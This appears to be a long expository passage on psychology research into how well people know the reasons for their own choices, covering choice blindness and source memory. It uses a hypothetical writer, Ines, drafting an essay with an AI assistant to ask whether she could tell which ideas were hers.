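Each column averages 0.5. Subtracting that average leaves 0.3, −0.3 and 0 for her choices, and 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 for her report. Multiplying each choice difference by the matching report difference and adding the results gives 0.12 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.18. The squared differences add up to 0.18 for the choices and 0.24 for the report. The correlation is 0.18 divided by the square root of 0.18 × 0.24, or about 0.87. If she had swapped her answers for size and kitchen, the correlation would have been about −0.87.

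A correlation doesn't measure the general level of the answers, so Ines's would still be 0.87 if she halved every weight she reported. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between the two columns, which is about 0.13 for Ines.

### What people got right and wrong

The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. The average gaps were 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21 respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ines's report is invented, but it is about as accurate as a typical real one about homes.

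About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to score a perfect correlation. Fewer people choosing films did this. Without the participants who relied on a single attribute, the averages fall to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People could also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, but when the researchers looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the averages were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

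People were less accurate about their method. In the studies of homes, 35% and 36% described it entirely correctly, as did 47% in the study of films, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Most people got at least one part wrong, but some of those errors may come from the model. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they had set, it identified the right shortcuts only about 80 to 90% of the time.

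The accuracy about weights would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 people in decision science, mostly academics and graduate students, and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and the highest, made by three people, was 0.80. Senior faculty were less accurate than graduate students, predicting 0.32 on average. The group also predicted that 36% of participants would describe their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

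Individuals varied widely around these averages, from near-perfect accuracy to worse than chance. Each person's correlation is calculated from only nine pairs of numbers, so some of this spread is noise. Measuring how much would require retesting the same people. None of the traits tested reliably predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability, attention, experience of choosing homes or films, and people's questionnaire ratings of their own insight into themselves. If Ines told the researcher that she knows her own mind well, this study would give him no reason to trust her report more than anyone else's.

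### What outsiders could work out

Morris and colleagues recruited new participants for an observer comparison, which tests whether people explain their own choices better than outsiders who have seen the same choices. Each observer went through all 100 pairs that one of the original participants (the decider) had seen. For each pair, the observer saw which option the decider had chosen and had to click on it too. The observer then answered the same questions about the decider's weights and method. Only observers earned a bonus for accuracy, so if they did worse than deciders, lack of effort is unlikely to be the reason.

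The observers did worse than the deciders, whose average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. That puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also between 24% and 35% more likely to describe the method entirely correctly.

The observers saw the same choices and knew as much about what people generally want from a home, so neither of these things explains why the deciders did better. Only the deciders had access to what they had thought while comparing the homes, and they had probably used some of it. Nisbett and Wilson said this result would count as awareness, and they expected it to be rare.

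The observers' correlation of 0.63 is high for people with no access to the decider's thoughts, so much of the deciders' accuracy about homes could also have come from inference. The evidence for introspective access is the deciders' advantage over the observers, which was larger for films than for homes.

That advantage might come from another kind of private knowledge. Someone who has moved house three times may remember always regretting a small kitchen, or may simply believe they are the sort of person who hates one. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to their decider. The first finding is fairly persuasive, but the second is weaker because two people of the same age, sex and race can have quite different beliefs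 about themselves. The researchers accept that their data don't settle the matter.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, a preprint covering five experiments with 2,191 people, provides similar evidence about motives. It compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes, including outcomes for others, with the preferences their choices revealed. People's reports matched their choices better than observers' inferences did. When the researchers shifted people's social preferences, the reports changed to match. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misstate how much they cared about others. A similar bias could affect Ines's report if she would think less of herself for having been swayed by software.

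### Why earlier studies found less insight

Psychologists had for decades been comparing the weight people said they gave to each piece of information with the judgements they actually made, often with experts as participants. In *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971), Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the wider research on how people use information to make judgements.

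In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), two stockbrokers rated 128 invented companies. Each company was described by 11 factors, such as dividend yield and recent earnings, each set at one of two levels, such as high or low. Afterwards, each broker divided 100 points among the factors by importance. The first broker had picked the 11 factors himself and could give a detailed rationale for each, but only six made a significant difference to his ratings on their own. He had also recommended the second broker as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

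How well the brokers knew their own weights depended on how Slovic measured importance. His first index was how much a factor shifted the average rating. By that measure, the first broker's points were extremely close to the truth and the second broker's less so. His second index was the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explained, and by that measure both brokers were far off. The two indices can disagree because explained variation depends on the square of the shift. If one factor moves ratings by two points and another by one, a broker who answers "two thirds and one third" is exactly right by the first index but wrong by the second, which divides the importance 80 to 20.

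Slovic preferred the index that agreed with the brokers, partly because he thought experts should have some insight into their own judgements. That may be a sensible way to choose an index, but it means the close match isn't independent evidence that the brokers had such insight.

In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) shows how a correct report can look mistaken. He and his colleagues took a formula that used seven pieces of information to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. They applied it to a series of cases and analysed its outputs as they would a person's judgements. The analysis detected only five of the seven pieces of information. People in studies of self-insight typically seem to overestimate how many pieces of information they use, but someone who correctly said that the formula used seven would seem to overestimate too.

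The standard questions can also force people to misdescribe themselves. Many of the mental health practitioners in another of Rakow's studies said that they looked for further information only if earlier answers called for it, or let one consideration override the others. Someone who decides this way can't accurately answer a question that asks for fixed weights. Morris and colleagues make a related criticism of researchers in the 1970s and 1980s, who assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes in proportion. Only 40% of people did so in Morris and colleagues' own studies.

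Sher and Winkielman (2014) write that researchers looking for unconscious influences have an incentive to use insensitive tests of awareness, because they hope to find no awareness. Sher and Winkielman still expect even good tests to show gaps between what influences people and what people can report, because people can probably report only part of what goes on in their minds.

Another test is whether experts recognise their own policies, meaning the rules that describe how they judge. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, researchers asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. The doctors were no better at recognising a policy they had stated themselves than one the researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. If the stated policies had captured something about the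 doctors' thinking that the statistics missed, one would expect the doctors to recognise them more easily. Morris and colleagues count a 1992 article on this kind of self-knowledge, Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, among earlier work that gave mixed results and was much criticised for its methods.

### A stricter measure of self-knowledge

Better statistics don't always produce correlations as high as 0.80. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose 14 times among three homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners, each described by six attributes. Participants then stated what percentage of their decision each attribute had accounted for, a method called the Knowledge of Weights paradigm. These stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at about 0.5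 in all four domains, and at 0.39 in a later study of songs. Participants were highly confident in their answers throughout.

These figures measure something different from those of Morris and colleagues, which look much better. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across nine attributes. Ines would score well if she knew that size mattered more to her than the kitchen, even if that is true of nearly everyone. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation for each attribute across all the participants, to test whether, for example, the people who say they care most about commuting are the ones whose choices depend on it most. General knowledge of what people want from a home doesn't help here, because it doesn't distinguish one participant from another.

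Even perfect self-knowledge would not have produced a correlation of 1, because 14 choices give an imprecise estimate of a person's weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated participants who chose exactly as their stated weights implied, the correlations were between 0.59 and 0.65. Real participants' correlations were significantly lower than the simulated ones only for homes, but real participants did worse in every domain on two other measures.

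The stated weights also predicted new choices almost as well as weights estimated from people's earlier choices. In a study where people returned a day or two later, the estimated weights predicted 93% of the first session's choices and the stated weights 82%, but the researchers had derived the estimated weights from those same choices. For the second session's choices, the estimated weights predicted 84% and the stated weights 82%, while guessing would have got a third right.

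People in these experiments had real differences to base their choices on, unlike the shoppers who chose among identical stockings. In a commentary on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a philosopher compares the stocking study to testing colour vision in the dark. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so they had none to find by introspection and may have guessed instead. Introspection could still be reliable when people do choose for reasons. The philosopher adds that this would be hard to test, because the researcher would have to know the person's reason. Fitting models to 100 choices comes fairly close to meeting that requirement.

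### When an assistant drafts, ranks or frames

Ines's report about her essay is probably less reliable than the reports in these experiments. Participants choosing homes saw every attribute labeled, and the questions afterwards listed the same nine attributes. They could misjudge how much traffic had mattered, but they were unlikely to overlook it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes that a table doesn't spell out. When an assistant drafts text, its considerations appear unlabeled within sentences, mixed with the writer's own. Ines would have to identify what might have influenced her before she could judge how much it had.

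The instructions also told participants to watch how they were choosing, whereas a person writing with an assistant is usually thinking about the essay. Participants gave their reports soon after choosing. People who write with an assistant can do the same if the researcher asks as soon as the essay is finished, but not if someone asks Ines a month later why she supports the charge.

A system that ranks options may leave the labels intact. A letting site that sorts homes, for example, can still show the size and price of each one. But the order can also affect the choice, and the experiments don't show whether people would know that it had. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side, and in the studies of deciders they excluded anyone who had chosen the same side more than 80% of the time. This was a reasonable way to exclude inattentive people, but it would also have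 excluded anyone whom position influenced that strongly. A ranking can also keep some homes off the first page, and weights inferred from the homes a person compared contain no information about the homes they never saw.

Framing poses a different problem because it can change the weights themselves. The home studies did not try to alter what participants cared about, and their models treated each person's weights as constant. Suppose that Ines would normally give quiet a weight of 0.2, but an assistant describes every home in terms of how well she would sleep there, and her weight rises to 0.5. If she then reports 0.5, she is right about how she chose. But her report would be just as accurate if the weight had always been 0.5, so its accuracy is no evidence of whether the assistant changed it. The preprint on motives leaves the same gap, because people can notice that they now care more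 about others without knowing what caused the change.

Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer to Ines's situation. Earlier researchers have found that subtle visual cues can change how people choose between options like these. The experiment would expose people to such a cue, whose effect they would be unlikely to guess, and test whether they can report how their way of choosing changed. Even if they could, they might not know that the cue caused the change.

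## Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

Researchers can also test explanations by handing people an option they rejected and asking why they chose it. People often don't notice the switch and explain the choice anyway. Psychologists call such explanations confabulation.

### What counts as confabulation

People confabulate when they sincerely explain a choice or belief without realizing that their explanation isn't based on what produced it. If Ines knew that the assistant had talked her into supporting the charge, but she denied it to seem independent, she would be lying. If she couldn't remember where the point about fumes near schools came from, and said so, she would merely have forgotten. Forgetting becomes confabulation only if she fills the gap with a plausible story and mistakes it for a memory.

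A correct guess is harder to classify. Suppose Ines states firmly that her nephew's asthma convinced her, when she has only worked out that it would convince an aunt, and she happens to be right. Whether she has confabulated depends on whether a confabulation has to be false. If she says "I suppose it was my nephew's asthma", she knows that she is guessing, so she isn't confabulating even if she is wrong.

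Most early research on confabulation dealt with patients, whose explanations were often obviously false. Observers recognise confabulation in those cases by its falsehood, which is a reason to include falsehood in the definition. However, if two people arrive at their explanations in exactly the same way and one is right by luck, a definition that requires falsehood would treat them differently only because of that luck. It would also rule out the view that Johansson and colleagues attribute to Nisbett and Wilson, that every introspective report contains some confabulation, usually of a plausible kind.

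If the definition doesn't require the explanation to be false, it needs some other limit, or it would cover every inference people make about themselves. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him may have inferred that reason, but he wouldn't have given it if the stranger had never hit him. A rough test is therefore whether the explanation would have changed if the cause had been different. If Ines would have credited her nephew's asthma even if the assistant had done all the persuading, her explanation isn't grounded, and a listener shouldn't rely on it even when it is true.

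### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced choice blindness with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one in each pair. Participants had to explain six of their choices, and for three of these, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had not chosen.

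The experimenter made the swap by holding up two photographs, each hiding a card that showed the other face. When the participant pointed at one, he laid both photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card about two seconds after the faces disappeared, then explained the choice while looking at the woman they had rejected. The card trick lets researchers identify a particular person who didn't make the choice they are explaining, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study could show only that some shoppers must have been wrong about the effect of position.

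Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Some had two or five seconds to look at each pair, and others had as long as they liked. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps as they happened, but no more than 27%, even when the faces looked quite different. Across all the conditions, the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd. He then explained the trick and asked anyone who had suspected it to pick out the swapped photographs. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. This figure counts every sign of detection, including those from people who also picked out unswapped photographs.

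Before revealing the trick, the interviewer described an imaginary experiment in which someone secretly swaps the faces. Of the participants who had missed all three swaps a few minutes earlier, 84% said they would notice such a swap. People often defend their independence in the same way, by saying they would have noticed if someone had influenced them.

How often people detect a swap varies with the material. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports a later experiment in which 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones.

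### What people said about the wrong face

Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the face in the participant's hand had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman but was holding a photograph of a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. He may well like dark hair, but it can't have been why he chose the blonde. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said she had chosen it for the smile. Many fitted either woman because they mentioned something both had, such as a nose or a personality. Johansson and colleagues treated an explanation as definitely about one face only when three independent raters all agreed.

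The researchers expected people to be less sure, less enthusiastic and vaguer about the details when explaining a swapped choice, one they hadn't made. But raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in certainty, emotion or detail. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of their explanations.

In 2006, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences in the wording. They had another 80 people choose between faces and recorded their reasons. After removing the swaps that participants had detected and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Some participants answered briefly, averaging 20 words. The experimenter encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute, and they averaged 97.

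The researchers counted pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, tenses, expressions of doubt such as "perhaps", and many other features. They also checked for signs that other researchers had found in lies, such as using "I" and "me" less often. Only two measures differed between real and swapped choices, and only in the longer answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005.

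Chance could easily have produced both differences. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 30 comparisons can be expected to produce one or two false alarms. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for 30 is about 0.17%. The probabilities for the two differences here were 1.9% and 1.6%, both well above that threshold.

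Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that finding no reliable difference doesn't prove there is none. Their method was sensitive enough to find more than twenty differences between the men's and women's explanations. But they also point out that untrained people can barely tell lies from truthful statements by their wording, and that specialised software is only about 60 to 65% accurate. Since liars and truthful speakers draw on quite different sources and still sound much the same, similar wording is weak evidence that people arrive at explanations of real and swapped choices in the same way.

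People may explain a real choice the same way they explain one they did not make, by looking for something attractive in the photograph they are holding. After a real choice, this method would often give a correct answer, because the features that attracted them are still visible. But people may instead remember their reasons after a real choice and improvise only when the photograph isn't the one they chose. The word counts can't distinguish between these possibilities. The deciders' advantage over observers in the home-rental studies suggests that ordinary explanations contain at least some information that observers lack.

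One might also object that introspection hasn't failed here, because the experimenter misled participants about which face they had chosen. If you trust that the photograph in your hand is the one you picked, it is sensible to conclude that you liked something about it. This makes the participants' answers reasonable, but it also means they were inferring their reasons from the photograph. Johansson and colleagues conclude only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. But the experiments do establish that a confabulated explanation can be as fluent and confident as any other, so the fluency and confidence of Ines's answer are no sign that it is accurate.

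### Reversed moral opinions

In a commentary on the 2006 article by Johansson and colleagues, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier. They suggested trying the method on moral decisions, which they expected to be more resistant to it.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to combat terrorism. The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed behind. The page now showed the opposite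 of two of the statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should not be allowed to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including the two reversed ones. Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. They were more likely to notice a reversal when they had strongly agreed or disagreed, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at an extreme end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

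Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts to judge what participants had argued. Based on their unanimous judgements, 53% of participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

These people may have sincerely believed their arguments were good, but they mistakenly gave them as the reasons for ratings that expressed the opposite view.

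Hall and colleagues suggest that being willing to argue the other side of a question such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict may be healthier than holding an extreme opinion that nothing can change. A participant who defends a reversed answer examines a case they might otherwise have dismissed, and may end up with a more considered opinion, although they are mistaken about where it came from.

### Whether opinions move towards the planted answer

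Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick straight away, so the study couldn't show whether the reversed opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. In two experiments, 140 and 232 people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these, chosen at random, to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant, while the others also had to give reasons for it. Everyone could press a button to change an answer.

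Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They rated the same statements again on paper later in the session, and once more about a week later. The following average shifts towards the planted answer, in points on the 100-point line, are sums of estimates that Strandberg and colleagues obtained from both experiments together.

| Altered answers | Same session | A week later |
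|---|---|---|
| Accepted and explained | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted, not explained | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected and explained | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected, not explained | 3.0 | 1.5 |

After a week, 41% of the altered answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original opinion. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

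The table probably exaggerates the effect of accepting a false answer, because participants tended to accept alterations to opinions they weren't sure of, and such opinions may drift anyway. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, whether accepted or corrected, with the unaltered ones. In the same session, the altered answers moved about 12 or 13 points further. A week later, the difference was 4.6 points in the first experiment and 7.3 in the second. If correcting an answer left the opinion unchanged, the accepted half would account for the whole difference, and their average shift after a week would be about twice as large, or roughly 9 and 15 points.

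Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that explaining an accepted answer made the shift much larger, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In both experiments, participants who had to explain their answers corrected about 10 percentage points more of the alterations than those who did not. The participants who still accepted an alteration may therefore have been those whose opinions were easiest to move. When Strandberg and colleagues compared all the altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, which could have been chance. In the second experiment, people who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not shift noticeably more.

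In Scientific American, the researchers suggest that opinions change because nobody is arguing with the participant. People usually defend themselves against criticism from others, but here they believe the opinion is already theirs, so they are free to consider its merits.

The effects may not last in every setting or extend to how people vote. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people came to prefer the faces they had wrongly received, but Strandberg and colleagues report that this preference had gone a week later. Strandberg's doctoral dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, explores effects on voting intentions in studies run close to real elections. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change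 in voting intentions in Argentina, in contrast to earlier results from Sweden.

Someone whose opinion had shifted in this way would struggle to say accurately a week later where their new opinion came from. They would remember no attempt to persuade them, and any arguments they remembered would be their own. An observer with only a transcript of the session would also find that everything said in favour of the new opinion came from the participant.

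### Whether people really fail to notice

Moore and Haggard also objected that participants might suspect something but be reluctant to tell the experimenter. Some evidence supports them. In the adolescent experiment in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10% showed at the time that they had noticed a swap, but more than half said afterwards that they had. Some may have kept quiet out of politeness. Others may not have noticed, but claimed they had once the questions gave them the idea, since few people like to admit being fooled.

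The questionnaires make it easier for participants to object to an altered answer, because anyone can say that they misread a statement or marked the wrong end of a scale. Hall and colleagues also told participants that they had no political agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions. Almost nobody suspected a trick, but people still corrected nearly half of the reversals, usually saying that they had been careless. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of their altered answers, mostly without suspecting that anyone had tampered with the form. So people were willing to speak up when an answer looked wrong. And if people had noticed an alteration but kept quiet out of politeness, it would be hard to explain why they still leaned towards the planted opinion on paper a week later.

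Inattention explains more, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them. But in an earlier version with men's faces on a screen, the researchers tracked the eyes of 18 people and found that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, yet still missed 63% of the swaps. They seem to have seen the new face without comparing it with the one they had chosen.

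Participants may also have forgotten the original face, but *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that poor memory alone doesn't produce choice blindness. In that experiment, 88 people detected about 40% of the changes to their ratings.

People may check what they did more closely than what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the reverse of choice blindness. Participants very confidently rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. In the card trick, the participant points at a photograph and receives a card from the same place, so the action seems to have had its intended result. If people rely on this kind of check, they can accept the wrong face without consulting their preference.

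A further objection is that people miss changes only to choices that hardly matter to them. Confidence does matter. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, participants' original confidence averaged 77 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected and 58 for those they accepted. This may also explain why Rieznik and colleagues, in Argentina, found lower confidence in altered answers even when participants hadn't detected the alteration. They took this as a sign of unconscious detection, but if people mostly miss changes to opinions they were unsure of, confidence in the undetected ones would be lower anyway.

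Still, a confidence of 58 is well above complete uncertainty, and people in the park missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme answers. People also miss switches between clearly different options. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, the Lund researchers described a supermarket tasting stall where they secretly switched the jam or tea that shoppers had chosen. Even when choosing between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, shoppers noticed no more than a fifth of the switches on the spot, and fewer than half by any measure.

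Strong political interest only partly protects people from missing changes to their answers. Politically active people in the park noticed more reversals when discussing current issues than when discussing general principles. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, however, self-rated political involvement made no difference, while people who did better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more of the altered answers.

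Ines had no settled view when she started writing, so in that respect she is more like the people who accepted altered answers than those who corrected them. Nobody lied to her about what she had written, and unlike the participants, she could read and delete each suggestion. But once a suggestion was part of her essay, it looked like her own opinion. If a researcher then asked her to explain it, she might defend it as readily as people in the park defended ratings they had never given. The swap experiments don't test this, because their participants didn't help make the changes.

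## Remembering whether an idea was one's own

A month after finishing her essay, Ines may remember the point about fumes near schools but not whether she or the assistant came up with it. Psychologists distinguish memory for an idea itself from source memory, which is memory for where an idea or text came from. Once some time has passed, a person needs source memory to say accurately who first produced an idea.

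### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account, the source monitoring framework, in which memories don't include a record of their origin, so people have to judge it from the memory's qualities. Memories of something a person read or heard tend to include sights, sounds, a time and a place, while memories of their own ideas tend to include traces of the effort of thinking them up. People usually make this judgement quickly, without noticing. They can also check it more slowly, by trying to recall further details or asking whether they are likely to have had such an idea. When a memory contains little detail, they rely on cruder cues, such as how familiar it feels or how easily it comes to mind.

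The framework predicts when people will make mistakes. If two sources produce similar material, people can't tell from its qualities which source it came from. If the sources take turns within one session, time and place don't distinguish them either. And if a person rewords or develops someone else's idea, that work leaves the same traces of effort as coming up with it. Writing with an assistant creates all these conditions. Ines's assistant continued her sentences in her document, between passages she had typed herself, and she could edit whatever she accepted.

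### Early experiments on unconscious plagiarism

People commit unconscious plagiarism, also known as cryptomnesia, when they present someone else's idea as their own without realising it. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, calls the source monitoring framework the most plausible explanation.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the usual experiment in 1989. Groups of students took turns naming members of a category. Each student later tried to recall only their own answers, and then to think of ones nobody had given. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), the students mistook other people's ideas for their own in 3 to 9% of cases. They made this mistake more often in writing than in speech, according to a 1994 book quoted in The Marginalian (2014).

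Some of these errors may not have been sincere. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) explains that Brown and Murphy required students to list as many answers as they had originally given. A student who had given four and could remember only three had to fill the last space, perhaps with an answer they suspected was someone else's. When later researchers let people leave spaces blank, people still claimed others' ideas.

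The error rate also depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. A word hidden in a grid looks the same whoever spots it, so people may remember little that would tell them who found it. In the three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people recalled the ideas all affected how often they claimed other people's responses as their own.

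People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own ideas to someone else. Earlier studies had found this more often than plagiarism, but their participants worked in groups, where an idea whose source they had forgotten probably did come from someone else. Hollins and colleagues avoided this problem by having people work in pairs. Participants gave some of their own ideas when trying to recall their partner's, and some of their partner's when trying to recall their own. The first error made up a larger share of the answers in its task than the second did. So Ines could also credit the assistant with a point that was hers.

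### Improving someone else's idea

The kind of mistake people make depends partly on what they did with the idea. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students suggest unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. In a second experiment, students suggested ways to improve things like their course or the city centre. Right afterwards, each student wrote down three improvements to some of the group's ideas, either for their own use or for an older person's. They only imagined other ideas, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to list their own original ideas and were told not to guess.

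The table gives the average number of other people's ideas that students listed as their own. Each row covers about 12 ideas from other people.

| What the student had done with the ideas | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Imagined them | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Improved them for own use | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Improved them for an older person | 1.35 | 1.59 |

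Combining these averages with the number of ideas that students correctly recalled as their own gives the share of ideas on their lists that came from someone else. Among the ideas they had improved, this share was 36% in the first experiment and 41% in the second. Among the ideas they had done nothing with, it was 16% and 27%.

Perfect and Stark tested whether people claim improved ideas because those ideas have become more personal. Students claimed almost the same number of ideas whether they had adapted them to their own lives or for an older person, which counts against that explanation. Earlier experiments by Perfect and Stark had ruled out two others. People who imagined ideas that someone else had already improved didn't claim them unusually often, so the added detail wasn't responsible. Participants were also told that judges had rated some ideas as better than others. These ratings,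 which were arbitrary, made no difference to which ideas participants later recalled as their own, but the number of improvements did.

The remaining explanation is that the work of improving an idea resembles the work of coming up with it. Imagining an idea helped students remember their own ideas about as well as improving did, but it left a different kind of memory trace and didn't reliably increase plagiarism. In the earlier experiments, improving an idea still increased plagiarism when people were paid to avoid it, and the increase was larger after a longer delay. Improving an idea twice led to as much as 13 times the usual amount of plagiarism.

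Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones that measured both kinds of mistake. People credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas, but the pattern reversed for ideas they had improved. Ines may therefore remember that the assistant wrote a sentence she accepted unchanged, but be more likely to claim a point she put into her own words.

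### Ideas and sentences made with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this kind of situation with 184 people in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They first entered five ideas for each problem, using one to three keywords per idea, and then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence.

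A chatbot was available for every other problem in the first step and for every other sentence in the second. When participants had the chatbot, they had to copy its text into the answer box and could edit it only by deleting. When they didn't, the software blocked pasting. The researchers therefore knew when each person had used the chatbot. Every participant produced all four combinations of ideas and sentences written with or without it.

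About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 new ones. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would test their memory. Participants said whether they remembered working on each sentence. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, answered the same question about the wording, and rated their confidence in each answer.

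They recognised 87% of their own sentences, but also claimed to remember 27% of the unfamiliar ones. The next table shows how often they correctly identified the source of the sentences they recognised. The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
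| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. If they had completely forgotten where it came from and guessed at random, they would have been wrong only half the time. They could have been sincere, but a listener would have been right more often by believing the opposite of what they said.

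### Separating memory from guessing

The percentages combine memory and guessing. Someone who answered "on my own" to every question would be right about all of their own ideas without remembering the source of any. Zindulka and colleagues therefore fitted a multinomial processing tree, which treats each answer as the result of a series of steps. A person may or may not recognise the item. If they do, they either remember its source or guess.

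According to the model, participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they said they had used AI for 43% of the ideas and 60% of the sentences. The difference in memory is unsurprising, because they were looking at the sentence but had to recall the idea behind it.

The model uses a single guessing rate for all ideas, no matter who wrote the sentence. The table suggests that the author of the sentence mattered a great deal. Let m be the probability that someone remembers an idea's source and g the probability that they guess "with AI" if they don't. For sentences that participants had written themselves:

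Chatbot's idea: m + (1 − m) × g = 0.377

Own idea: m + (1 − m) × (1 − g) = 0.924

Adding the two equations gives 1 + m = 1.301, so m is about 0.30 and g is about 0.11. This means that when people had written the sentence but forgotten where the idea came from, they claimed the idea as their own 89% of the time. For the chatbot's sentences, the same calculation gives an m of about 0.43 and a g of about 0.63, so people claimed only 37% of the ideas whose source they had forgotten.

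This calculation assumes that people remember the source equally well whether the idea was theirs or the chatbot's. If they remember their own ideas better, 89% is too high. But the true figure can't be below 62%, because even if people never remembered that an idea had come from the chatbot, they would still have had to claim 62% as their own to produce the result in the table.

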